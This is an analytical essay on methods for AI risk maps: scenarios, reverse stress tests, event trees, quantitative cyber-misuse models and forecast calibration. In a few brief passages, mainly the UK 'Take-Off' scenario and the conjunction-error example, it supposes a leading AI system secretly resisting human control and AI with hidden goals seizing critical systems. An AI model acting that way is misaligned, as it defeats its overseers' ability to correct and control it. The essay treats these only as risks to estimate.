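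Another solution is to cap the size of the loss. A scoring system does this when its top category has no upper limit, because every loss above the category's threshold gets the same score. The cap keeps speculative losses from dominating the ranking, but it also makes a measure that would reduce an extinction to a disaster with two million deaths appear to achieve nothing.

This worry is a good reason not to rank every risk with one formula, but it doesn't justify ignoring the AI catastrophes in the Delphi study. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with practical safeguards. Those figures may be far too high, but even the lowest tournament estimate, a 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths, amounts to 80,000 expected deaths without counting future generations. A map could rank risks by expected loss where experts have reasonable evidence, and list the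 more speculative ones separately with their break-even probabilities. A minister could then approve €20 million for model security without deciding whether extinction should rank above flooding.

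## What do scenarios and stress tests add to a map?

A point on a risk map shows an estimate but not the reasoning behind it. If officials give an AI-enabled attack on hospitals a 3% chance, readers can't tell from the map what would have to happen first, how the figure would change if AI advanced faster, or whether the hospitals would cope. Scenarios, stress tests and quantitative risk models can each supply part of this information.

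| Method | Procedure | Output | Use with a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative scenarios | Combine a few major uncertainties into contrasting futures | Descriptions of possible worlds, usually without probabilities | Shows which entries and measures depend on how AI develops |
| Stress test | Start with a shock and calculate the damage | An estimated loss | Helps to place an entry on the impact axis |
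| Reverse stress test | Start with an unacceptable loss and look for causes | A list of causes and weaknesses | Finds entries missing from the map |
| Quantitative risk model | Split a path to harm into steps and estimate each one | A probability or an expected loss | Gives a reason for an entry's position and for any later move |

### Official AI scenarios for 2030

The newest official set is the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June. It contains five futures:

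- Slow Burn: AI progress slows, and defences contain most harms.
- Open Frontier: progress slows, but models that anyone can download come close to the best ones, and malicious use spreads.
- Augmented Growth: progress continues, people stay involved in most work, and international standards keep AI systems mostly secure.
- Transformation Economy: progress continues, and AI replaces large numbers of office workers.
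- Take-Off: AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task, and the leading system secretly resists human control.

Each of these describes a whole world in 2030, whereas a reasonable worst-case scenario on the British matrix describes a single emergency.

The office developed its method in 2023 for an earlier set of scenarios. It chose five factors that were important and very uncertain, and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed those that made little sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most varied and informative. The 2026 edition has six factors: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every factor.

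The scores help show what drives a risk. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, the lowest level, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. In Open Frontier, powerful models are easier to obtain and attackers generally outpace defenders. Someone mapping AI-enabled cyber attacks should therefore watch who can get good models and how fast defences improve, as well as what the best model can do.

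The Government Office for Science gave its scenarios no probabilities because it treated likelihood as outside the scope of its work. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, also gives none. It describes four paths, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The nine experts interviewed for the paper mostly expected progress to slow or continue, but all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

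The two sets of scenarios differ most at the lower end. The OECD paper uses evidence up to October 2025, and in its lowest scenario AI stays at roughly its level from that date until 2030, but AI is already well past that level. Even in the slowest British scenario, AI in 2030 is substantially more capable than it was in mid-2026, so that scenario is the better choice for a cautious forecast.

It would be better to estimate an entry's position separately under each British scenario than to give each scenario a probability and take an average. The scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and the real future could combine parts of several, so their probabilities needn't add up to 100%. If experts gave an attack on the power grid a 2% chance in a world like Slow Burn and 10% in a world like Take-Off, the map could show a bar from 2% to 10%.

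The bar would be much shorter on a map that ended in 2028, because the British scenarios have little time to diverge within a two-year horizon. In those scenarios, progress slows only after 2028 or reaches its most dramatic levels from 2029.

### Testing a measure against several futures

Officials mainly use such scenarios to check whether a policy would still work if the world changed. They take each scenario in turn and ask what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they should change now. The British scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government so that officials can add their own.

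Suppose a government wants AI companies to check customers' identities before giving them access to powerful models. In Take-Off, a partnership between the US government and leading American companies controls the best models, so checks could stop many attackers. In Open Frontier, attackers could avoid the checks by downloading a model that is almost as good. Repairing hospital software faster would help in both scenarios, so it is the safer choice for a government that can't tell which one to expect.

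But a measure that works in every scenario isn't always the best one. Suppose one measure would avoid €10 million of losses in every scenario, while another that costs the same would avoid €200 million in a world like Take-Off and nothing elsewhere. The second avoids more expected losses if the chance of such a world is above 5%. Officials who refuse to estimate that chance can't use expected losses to choose between the two.

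They also have to decide which futures to test. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable, and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about the consequences for patients and staff. These scenarios are a sensible choice for planning how the health service will use AI, but are less suitable for planning against cyber attacks on hospitals, because they leave out Open Frontier, in which attackers do especially well.

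### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, since every detail is one more thing that has to come true. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, a mistake called the conjunction error. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) with 115 participants at a forecasting conference, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

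The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine. AI scenarios are easy to imagine for the same reason. In Take-Off, AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems, the United States merges its leading AI companies into a partnership with the government, and China nationalises its AI sector. Suppose the first development has a 5% chance, the second has a 50% chance if the first occurs, and the third has a 40% chance if both occur. All three together then have a 1% chance, so a reader who gives the whole story 5% overestimates it fivefold.

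Working through several scenarios can also distort forecasts. Philip Tetlock reports in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts who had imagined various futures for a country in detail tended to give too much probability to too many of them, so that their probabilities added up to more than 100%.

In field experiments by Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015), professionals judging long-term infrastructure investments more often preferred flexible options after using several scenarios. Flexibility is usually sensible when the future is uncertain, but the experiments didn't measure how the investments turned out.

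The Government Office for Science says its earlier scenarios are in regular demand and that departments across government have used them. This suggests officials find the scenarios helpful, but not that their policies have improved. A government could test whether the scenarios improve policies by giving them to a random half of its policy teams and asking outside reviewers, who don't know which teams had them, to look for weaknesses in all the teams' plans.

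### The ECB's reverse stress test

In an ordinary stress test, analysts choose a shock, such as a deep recession, and calculate the damage. In a reverse stress test, they choose the damage and search for a shock that could cause it. ECB Banking Supervision ran a reverse test in 2026 because geopolitical events can hurt banks in many ways. For example, a war might ruin one bank's farming customers and another's trading business.

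The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes a test in which 110 banks each had to devise a scenario that would lower their CET1 ratio by at least three percentage points. This ratio divides a bank's highest-quality capital, which absorbs losses first, by its risk-weighted assets. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would have to lose about €3 billion to reach that threshold.

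The ECB based the threshold on past crises. Over the previous 15 to 20 years, when a national banking sector in the EU lost capital in a given year, the median fall was about 225 to 250 basis points. About a fifth of the banks chose a target above 300. The threshold represents a severe loss rather than failure. According to Insurance Journal, the ECB's overall requirements and guidance for this ratio are 11.2% in 2026, so a bank that started at 15% and lost 300 basis points would still be above that level, at 12%.

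The banks most often built their scenarios around military conflicts, broken supply chains, sanctions, political instability and cyber attacks. About a quarter included a conflict in the Middle East. Most of the capital losses came from unpaid loans or lower interest income. The banks could not assume any new government support.

Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose the same share of capital. This could mean that a bank was unusually safe, or that its model was barely sensitive to shocks. The ECB also found several banks that predicted a large loss of capital but hardly any shortage of cash, although the two usually occur together in a crisis.

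Together, the banks' planned responses had a weakness that no bank could have found alone. To limit the damage, 59% of banks would suspend or cut dividends, 50% would reduce or stop new business, and 40% would sell loans or other assets. Selling assets is a reasonable plan for one bank, but if dozens sell at once, buyers will pay less. The ECB judged some plans too optimistic for this reason.

A mapmaker can't use the results to place risks on a probability axis, because the ECB asked each bank for the scenario that mattered most to it, not the most likely one. Separately from the capital target, the ECB asked which operational problems could arise in that scenario, and 86 of the 110 banks (78%) named cyber attacks. That share isn't the probability of a cyber attack, but it is a good reason to check that the map includes one.

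### A reverse stress test for one AI provider

In the same exercise, 44 banks named disruption of services from outside providers. These providers can include AI companies, and the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* warns that critical services could come to rely too heavily on supply chains controlled by a few firms.

Suppose a government office uses one company's AI model to process 100,000 benefit claims a day, and its staff can process another 20,000 by hand if they stop their other work. The office normally receives 100,000 claims a day. It decides that a backlog of 400,000 would be unacceptable, because many claimants would then miss their rent. (All the figures are invented.)

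An ordinary stress test might assume that the model goes offline for two days. The backlog would reach 160,000, and the office would pass. In a reverse test, the office starts from 400,000. Without the model the backlog grows by 80,000 a day, so it would take five days to get there. The office then looks for anything that could stop it from using the model for that long:

- a technical failure or cyber attack at the provider
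- a decision by the provider's home government to restrict foreign access
- the withdrawal of the model before the office has tested a replacement
- a security flaw that forces the office to switch the model off

It should also look for causes that don't involve an outage. If a faulty update made every decision unreliable for four days before anyone noticed, staff would have to recheck 400,000 claims. A map that listed only "provider outage" would miss this.

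The office could sign a contract with a second provider that can process 50,000 claims a day. The backlog would then grow by only 30,000 a day and take 13 days to reach the limit. But if hundreds of other organisations had chosen the same backup, the second provider might have room for only 10,000 of the office's claims a day, and the backlog would reach the limit in less than six days. The ECB found the same problem in the banks' plans to sell assets.

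The test would improve the map in two ways. The provider outage entry in the first section covers any outage of 24 hours or more, but a five-day outage matters far more to this office, so it should have its own estimate. The map also needs an entry for faulty updates. Experts would still have to judge how likely each event is.

### A probability built from steps

AI researchers usually deal with uncertainty through discussion or several scenarios rather than explicit probabilities, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Nuclear engineers often use an event tree instead. They start with an event such as a loss of cooling water, then draw branches for each safety system working or failing. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, much like a reverse stress test.

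The table shows a small event tree for an AI-enabled attack on hospitals, with invented figures. Experts give criminals a 50% chance of obtaining a sufficiently capable AI model by the end of 2028. If criminals obtain one, they have a 30% chance of breaking into a major hospital network. If they break in, emergency care has a 20% chance of stopping for at least a day.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability | After new evidence |
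|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals don't obtain a capable model | 1 − 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| They obtain one but don't break in | 0.5 × 0.7 | 35% | 35% |
| They break in, but emergency care continues | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 12% | 9% |
| Emergency care stops for at least a day | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 3% | 6% |

The last column shows what happens if an emergency exercise reveals that hospitals' backup procedures are worse than experts had thought. The chance that a break-in stops emergency care doubles from 20% to 40%, and the overall probability rises from 3% to 6%:

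0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 6%

On the British matrix, the attack would move up from the 1–5% band to the 5–25% band. Anyone could trace the move to the exercise and see that better backup procedures might move the attack down again.

Each figure has to be the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened. A group that can obtain an advanced model may also be unusually good at breaking into networks, so its chance of success could be higher than the average criminal's. Errors can also multiply. If the true probability of every step were one and a half times the estimate, the result would be 10% instead of 3%, and if every one were lower by the same factor, it would be about 0.9%.

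### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

SaferAI, a research organisation, led one of the first attempts to apply this approach to AI in detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) models nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The team chose the nine with cybersecurity experts, favouring attacks that were already common and that AI could plausibly make worse. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends this order of work, in which analysts describe the possible paths to harm before deciding which to quantify.

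Each model combines four factors:

Expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Small increases in all four factors multiply into a large one. If AI raised the number of attackers by 20%, attempts per attacker by 25%, the chance of success by 20% and the damage by 10%, the expected damage would almost double. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage does.

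They first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help, using police and government reports, data from security companies and past cases. To estimate how much AI would change each factor, they used two sets of test problems, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 security tasks. Experts estimated, for example, how likely a stage of an attack would be to succeed if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. When a new model solves harder tasks, an analyst can therefore read off a new estimate without starting again.

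This takes a lot of expert time. Of 43 specialists approached, nine agreed to take part, and they covered only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small firms. That model required about 50 estimates from each person in each round. For the other eight, the researchers used answers from an AI model playing five expert roles. Finally, a computer drew values from the experts' ranges many times to produce a distribution of possible damage.

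In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher when attackers had the best AI of October 2025 than when they had no AI. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. Expected damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms. One explanation from the AI-simulated experts is that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off some very high values and lowered the average. The fall may therefore be due more to the method than to any real effect of AI on these attackers.

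In the one model that used both human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these factors, the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

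The models also leave out improvements in defence, and they estimate average damage without modelling rare, extreme attacks separately. Both are among the things a mapmaker most needs to know about.

### Is it better to ask for the total directly?

Fabien, a commenter on SaferAI's summary of its work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, thinks the extra steps may make the answer worse. He suggested describing the AI model to experts and asking them for the total yearly damage, so that they could allow for effects the formula leaves out. For example, a very profitable attack would attract many more criminals, and heavy losses would push companies to improve their defences. He also argued that if experts agree on every step but disagree on the total, the formula merely hides their disagreement.

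SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may be imagining quite different attacks. A model with separate steps also shows where the risk comes from, unlike a single total. But SaferAI conceded that its models treat the factors as independent and don't capture how attackers and defenders react to each other. It was not sure that the gain from narrow questions outweighed the errors from combining the answers.

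The history of nuclear safety offers some support for SaferAI. In 1975 American researchers published the first large study of this kind for nuclear reactors. Critics attacked its probabilities, and the regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor faults rather than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such faults. A model can therefore help find weak points even when its estimate of the total risk is unreliable. Criminals are harder to model than reactors, though, because unlike reactor parts they adapt to new safeguards.

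*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, is closer to what the critic wanted. Worms are malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. Experts estimated the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026, then estimated it again assuming a particular AI capability was widely available. The median estimate roughly tripled. The sample was small, but a mapmaker could plot both estimates directly, with an arrow between them to show how much the capability raises the estimated chance.

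Comparing the two approaches can also reveal errors in either. Suppose experts put the total chance of an AI-enabled hospital shutdown at 10%, while the event tree gives 3%. The tree covers only one route, and attackers might have others. Or the experts may have had a vivid story in mind and made the conjunction error. Asking them to list the routes that make up the other seven percentage points would help show which explanation is right.

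## How accurate are the probabilities on such maps, and how fast do they go out of date?

Expected losses, joint probabilities and break-even points are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. Weather forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, but the makers of a five-year AI risk map have to wait until the five years are over to check their probabilities, and by then the AI systems they had in mind are obsolete.

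### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a mapmaker gives many events a 20% chance and about a fifth of them happen, those estimates are well calibrated. A single event can't show whether the estimates are well calibrated, because a 20% risk still happens one time in five.

The Brier score is the usual measure of how accurate a set of forecasts is. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each event and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

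Suppose two maps cover the same ten AI providers, two of which then have a day-long outage. Map A gives every provider a 20% chance:

(2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16

Map B gives a 50% chance to four providers, including the two that fail, and 0% to the other six:

(4 × 0.5² + 6 × 0²) / 10 = 0.10

Both maps are perfectly calibrated, but map B scores better because it distinguishes unreliable providers from reliable ones. Map A would not help an official choose a provider.

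The Brier score is a poor guide to rare harms. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a map puts it at 0.1%, the error worsens the map's score for that entry by less than one ten-thousandth of a point on average. Small differences on ordinary risks can therefore outweigh a tenfold error on a rare one. Scorers can instead use a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

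### Why nobody can score "high" or "moderate"

Suppose a map rates ten events "high" and six of them happen. The mapmakers did very well if "high" meant 60%, but badly if it meant 90%, since the chance of six or fewer would then have been about 1%. Unless they stated a probability range for "high" beforehand, they can choose whichever meaning suits them afterwards.

A scorer also needs a clear test of whether the event happened. One entry on the Council on Foreign Relations' list for 2026 is "growing political violence and popular unrest" in the United States. Two people reading the same news could disagree about whether that happened. To make the entry scorable, the Council would have to choose a data source, a threshold and a closing date. For example, the test could be "more politically motivated killings in 2026 than in 2025, according to a named database".

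When an event is hard to measure, the mapmakers can name a person to judge whether it has happened. One question in a forecasting tournament described below was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. This is an odd way to define the event, but it makes the answer easy to check.

### How many outcomes does a check need?

Suppose a map gives each of its risks a 10% chance, but the true rate is 20%. By convention, a good test raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when the map is right, and catches the error 80% of the time when the map is wrong. The number of independent outcomes it needs is roughly:

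n = [(1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 85

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power, and the square roots are the standard deviations of a single outcome at each rate. Smaller errors are much harder to detect. For example, it takes about 315 outcomes to detect that risks rated at 10% actually occur 15% of the time.

A map like the Delphi study's, which covers 24 risks over five years, yields 24 outcomes per cycle. If all 24 had a true chance of 10%, six or more catastrophes would happen less than 3% of the time, so six would be strong evidence that a map that put them at 10% was too optimistic. But even if the true chance were 20%, six or more would happen only about a third of the time. Collecting 85 outcomes would take four cycles, or 20 years.

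The test takes longer if the risks are correlated. In the earlier example, where a capability jump raises every risk at once, the correlation between any two risks is about 0.11. With that correlation, 24 outcomes provide about as much information on the average rate as seven independent ones, so the test would take more than 60 years.

Estimates for milder harms can be checked sooner. About 19 independent outcomes are enough to tell a 30% rate from a 60% one, so a mapmaker could test the estimates for "at least substantial" harm after a single cycle. Good calibration on those estimates would be some reason to trust the experts, but it wouldn't prove that their figures for catastrophe are right.

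Pentagon advisers faced the same difficulty with terrorism. According to Secrecy News, a 2009 report by JASON, a panel of scientists, concluded that nobody can validate a model of rare events that have not occurred. The panel saw some promise in assuming that rare events lie on a continuum with more frequent ones. On that assumption, it calculated a 7% chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 within ten years, but warned that the assumption might be false.

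Extrapolation of this kind is very sensitive to how quickly attacks become rarer as their cost rises. Suppose 100 AI-assisted attacks a year cost at least €1 million each. If each tenfold increase in cost makes attacks a fifth as common, an attack costing at least €10 billion happens about once in six years, compared with once in a hundred years if each increase makes them a tenth as common.

### Did the ECB's map for 2020 include a pandemic?

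The ECB's map listed eleven risk drivers, none of them about health. The closest was the global economic outlook, but there the ECB was worried about weak trade, volatile financial conditions and geopolitics. It expected global growth to stabilise within two years.

A supervisor can leave out an unlikely event and be unlucky, so an omission isn't necessarily a calibration error. But the British government put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, or about 9% over the ECB's three-year horizon. At that probability, a shock that could close much of the economy would have deserved a place on the map.

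The map was more accurate about effects than causes. One of its drivers was an abrupt fall in asset prices, and markets fell sharply in March 2020, but for a reason that wasn't on the map. The ECB had also warned that heavily indebted companies were vulnerable to shocks and that banks earned too little, and both weaknesses mattered in the pandemic.

The Council on Foreign Relations avoids this type of miss by leaving public health crises, earthquakes and severe weather out of its survey. Stares explains that their likelihood is "inherently unpredictable". Excluding them keeps the list focused on conflict, but it also means the survey's accuracy can't be tested against pandemics.

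Mapmakers could add an entry for the risks they leave out, with a probability that can be scored later. The ECB, for example, might have given a 15% chance to "a shock not on this map costs banks more than any shock on it". Over many editions, readers could then compare the probabilities given to this entry with how often such shocks occurred.

### The Council's 2026 list against the year so far

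The Council's survey is much easier to check because its horizon is only twelve months. The table compares four of its 30 entries with events up to early December 2026.

| Entry | Rated likelihood | What happened | Difficulty in scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct US strikes in Venezuela | High | US forces attacked on 3 January and captured President Maduro | None |
| Renewed armed conflict between Iran and Israel | Moderate | The United States and Israel have been at war with Iran since 28 February | The entry also specifies a cause |
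| US military strikes in Mexico | Low | Apparently none by late November | The year isn't over |
| Highly disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack on US critical infrastructure | Moderate | Many AI-assisted attacks, with limited known disruption | No definition of "highly disruptive" |

The Venezuela entry was a successful forecast, but not a very difficult one. By the time of the survey, the United States had already begun striking boats off the coast and building up its forces nearby, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Takeaways From CFR's 2026 Conflict Risk Assessment*.

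The Iran entry attributes the conflict to Iranian efforts to rebuild the country's nuclear programme and its network of allied groups. A strict scorer would have to decide whether those efforts caused the conflict. Mapmakers should leave causes out of an event's definition unless they want the probability of the event and the cause together, which can be no higher than that of the event alone.

The evidence on Mexico is indirect. CBS News' *U.S. flew surveillance drone over Mexico* reports that the United States helped Mexican forces find a drug lord in November. President Claudia Sheinbaum said that the two governments were only sharing intelligence and that American forces could not operate on the ground.

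### Has the AI-enabled cyberattack happened?

Attackers have used AI against American infrastructure. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes a series of attacks on water systems. In some towns, hackers altered the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. American officials warned in August that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that had played a key role in the attacks.

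The evidence grew towards the end of the year. On 30 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported many incidents involving tools that use language models to automate parts of an attack (MeriTalk, *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*). The victims included federal agencies and infrastructure operators. On 5 December the FBI said that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

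It is much less clear that any of these attacks was "highly disruptive". Sabin describes the disruption up to August as limited, CISA didn't say how many incidents there were, and the FBI didn't name the American agencies affected. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of the widespread technology outages in the autumn to technical faults. On the public evidence, a strict scorer would probably answer "not yet", though a lenient one could answer "yes" because of the boil-water notices.

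A scorer also has to decide what "AI-enabled" means. The FBI and six other US bodies issued the advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* in April 2026, four months before the warning about the AI-generated script. Experts told Sabin that AI mainly reduces the time and skill attackers need to exploit existing weaknesses. Some of the attacks might therefore have happened without AI.

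A "moderate" rating means an even chance, so its Brier score is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Checking calibration, however, requires knowing how many of the "moderate" events happened.

### Twenty-eight events at even odds or better

The Council's experts gave 28 of the 30 events at least an even chance, so if they were well calibrated, 14 or more should happen in an average year. They rated eight events "high", 20 "moderate" and two "low". If we take these labels to mean 75%, 50% and 25%, the expected number is 16.5.

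Four entries are far too few to tell whether the experts were right, especially since these four weren't a random sample. Even a complete count for one year would leave a lot of doubt. If 20 independent events each have a 50% chance, between 6 and 14 of them will happen about 96% of the time. One year of results could easily fail to show that a panel was badly overconfident.

Scoring the older editions could settle the matter. The Council on Foreign Relations has run its *Preventive Priorities Survey* 18 times with 30 events each, which makes about 540 outcomes, many more than the 85 in the earlier calculation (although wars in the same region are correlated). But the survey's archive page gives only short summaries of the editions since 2012 and no accuracy scores, and its summaries for 2015 and 2016 are copies of those for 2017 and 2018. Scoring the series would therefore require going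 back to the original reports and writing a test for each event. This would be tedious but inexpensive, and readers would then know how far to trust the next list.

### Do proven forecasters know better than AI experts?

Superforecasters are the people with the best records of accurate predictions over short periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought superforecasters together with experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

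The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects including AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

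| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad, treated as a yes-or-no forecast, has a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, only slightly better. Someone who knew nothing about AI and answered 50% would have scored 0.25.

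Over all 38 questions, though, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. For example, they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat the simple assumption that nothing would change. That assumption did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, but it would have been very inaccurate for the AI benchmarks.

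These results weaken the case for trusting superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk over the experts' higher ones. They don't show that the experts are right about extinction, because someone can correctly predict a test score and still be wrong about what a powerful AI system would do. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

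The next group of questions resolves in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance on the question about Bostrom and artificial general intelligence, and domain experts gave 9%. The institute also wants to learn then whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks.

### Estimates of catastrophe that don't measure the same thing

The Delphi experts' estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, while the forecasting tournaments' estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Their different thresholds for a catastrophe (see the section on extreme harms) could explain the whole gap. If one in a hundred catastrophes under the Delphi definition also met the tournaments' threshold of 800 million deaths, the 21.5% would fall to about 0.2%, which is within the tournaments' range. Nobody knows the real ratio, so one figure can't be converted into the other.

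Another difference is that the Delphi figures are means, whereas forecasting tournaments usually report medians. A few very worried participants can raise a mean a great deal but would hardly affect a median.

Saeri and colleagues write that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They also note that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. But they describe their results as broadly consistent with estimates on forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. On a map with tenfold bands, a difference that large could still shift a risk by a whole band.

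A warning without a number is even harder to compare. Suppose a leading AI researcher warns of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. "High" could mean 10% or 60%, and a takeover might kill billions of people or, at first, nobody. The warning could still be useful evidence if the researcher described a mechanism that others could look for in current systems. Before plotting the warning, the mapmaker should ask the researcher and their critics to agree on a test for "takeover", give a probability that one happens by a fixed date, and name something they could observe within the next year that would change their minds.

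### How quickly the inputs age

Estimates that depend on AI progress can go out of date well before a map's horizon ends. The tournament's participants made their forecasts in 2022, and AI systems reached gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad about three years later. A five-year map made then from the superforecasters' expectations would have understated AI's mathematical ability for its last two years.

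The last round of the Delphi study and the Council's survey for 2026 both took place in November 2025, a year before CISA's alert about automated attack tools. Their probabilities may still be right, since the experts may have expected such tools, and CISA said the tools target the same vulnerabilities as before. But some estimates depend directly on which AI models attackers can get. In the event tree in the previous section, criminals had a 50% chance of obtaining a sufficiently capable model by the end of 2028. If anyone could download one tomorrow, that probability would rise to 100%, and the chance of a hospital shutdown would rise from 3% to 6%.

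World events can also make a survey out of date. The United Nations collected answers for its 2026 risk report between 19 February and 24 April. The war with Iran began nine days into that period, so some respondents answered before it and others during it. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war*, large-scale war has risen 16 places since 2024, more than any other risk, in the ranking of how soon people expected each risk. The report didn't appear until September.

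A probability with a fixed deadline goes out of date even if nothing happens. If the danger is constant, a 20% chance over two years falls to about 11% when one year is left. A reader who relies on the old 20% at that point will overestimate the remaining risk.

### When should a map change?

When a map is revised once a year, experts can compare all the risks at once, readers know when to expect a new edition, and nobody rewrites the map after every alarming headline. Stares acknowledges that such assessments need regular updates, and the Council publishes an online conflict tracker between surveys. But a yearly map can be badly wrong for months when AI changes as fast as it did in 2026.

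The British government now continuously reassesses the risks behind its register. Officials can revise the entry for a cyber attack when new evidence arrives, without waiting to review floods and strikes too. But the estimates on one map may then have different dates. If officials raised the figure for AI-assisted attacks in November but last looked at power cuts in January, comparing the two could mislead readers. Each entry should show the date of its last review.

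A third approach is to choose measurable indicators in advance and update an entry when one of them crosses a threshold. This takes some of the judgement out of deciding *when* to look again. Suppose experts give a major AI-enabled attack a 10% chance. They think that a certain warning sign, such as a sharp rise in automated break-ins, has a 60% chance of appearing if such an attack is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. When the sign appears, the probability becomes:

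(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%

If the sign does not appear by the agreed date, the probability falls to about 5%. Mapmakers often forget to lower it, so their estimates only go up.

Good indicators are hard to find. CISA said the new attack tools mainly increase attackers' speed and scale. The number of organisations attacked would be an obvious measure of scale, but CISA didn't publish that figure. Speed may be easier to track. MeriTalk cites research by the security company Elastic showing that attackers used stolen passwords and other credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. How the threshold is defined also matters. If the trigger were "AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad", officials would need to decide beforehand whether a gold-level score outside the official competition counted.

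Frequent updates also complicate scoring. A mapmaker who raises an estimate to 99% the day before an attack shouldn't get credit for foresight. One solution is to score the estimate for every day and take the average. If a map shows 10% for nine months and 60% for the last three, and the attack then happens, its score is 0.65:

(0.75 × 0.9²) + (0.25 × 0.4²) = 0.65

That is better than the 0.81 for a map that stayed at 10%, but much worse than the 0.16 for one that stayed at 60%. The calculation is possible only if the mapmakers keep every old version.

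### Giving more weight to experts who have been right

Most expert surveys give every expert's answer equal weight. The best-known alternative is Roger Cooke's "classical model", which analysts have used for risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon find out. For an AI map, one question might be how many companies will report an AI-assisted break-in next quarter.

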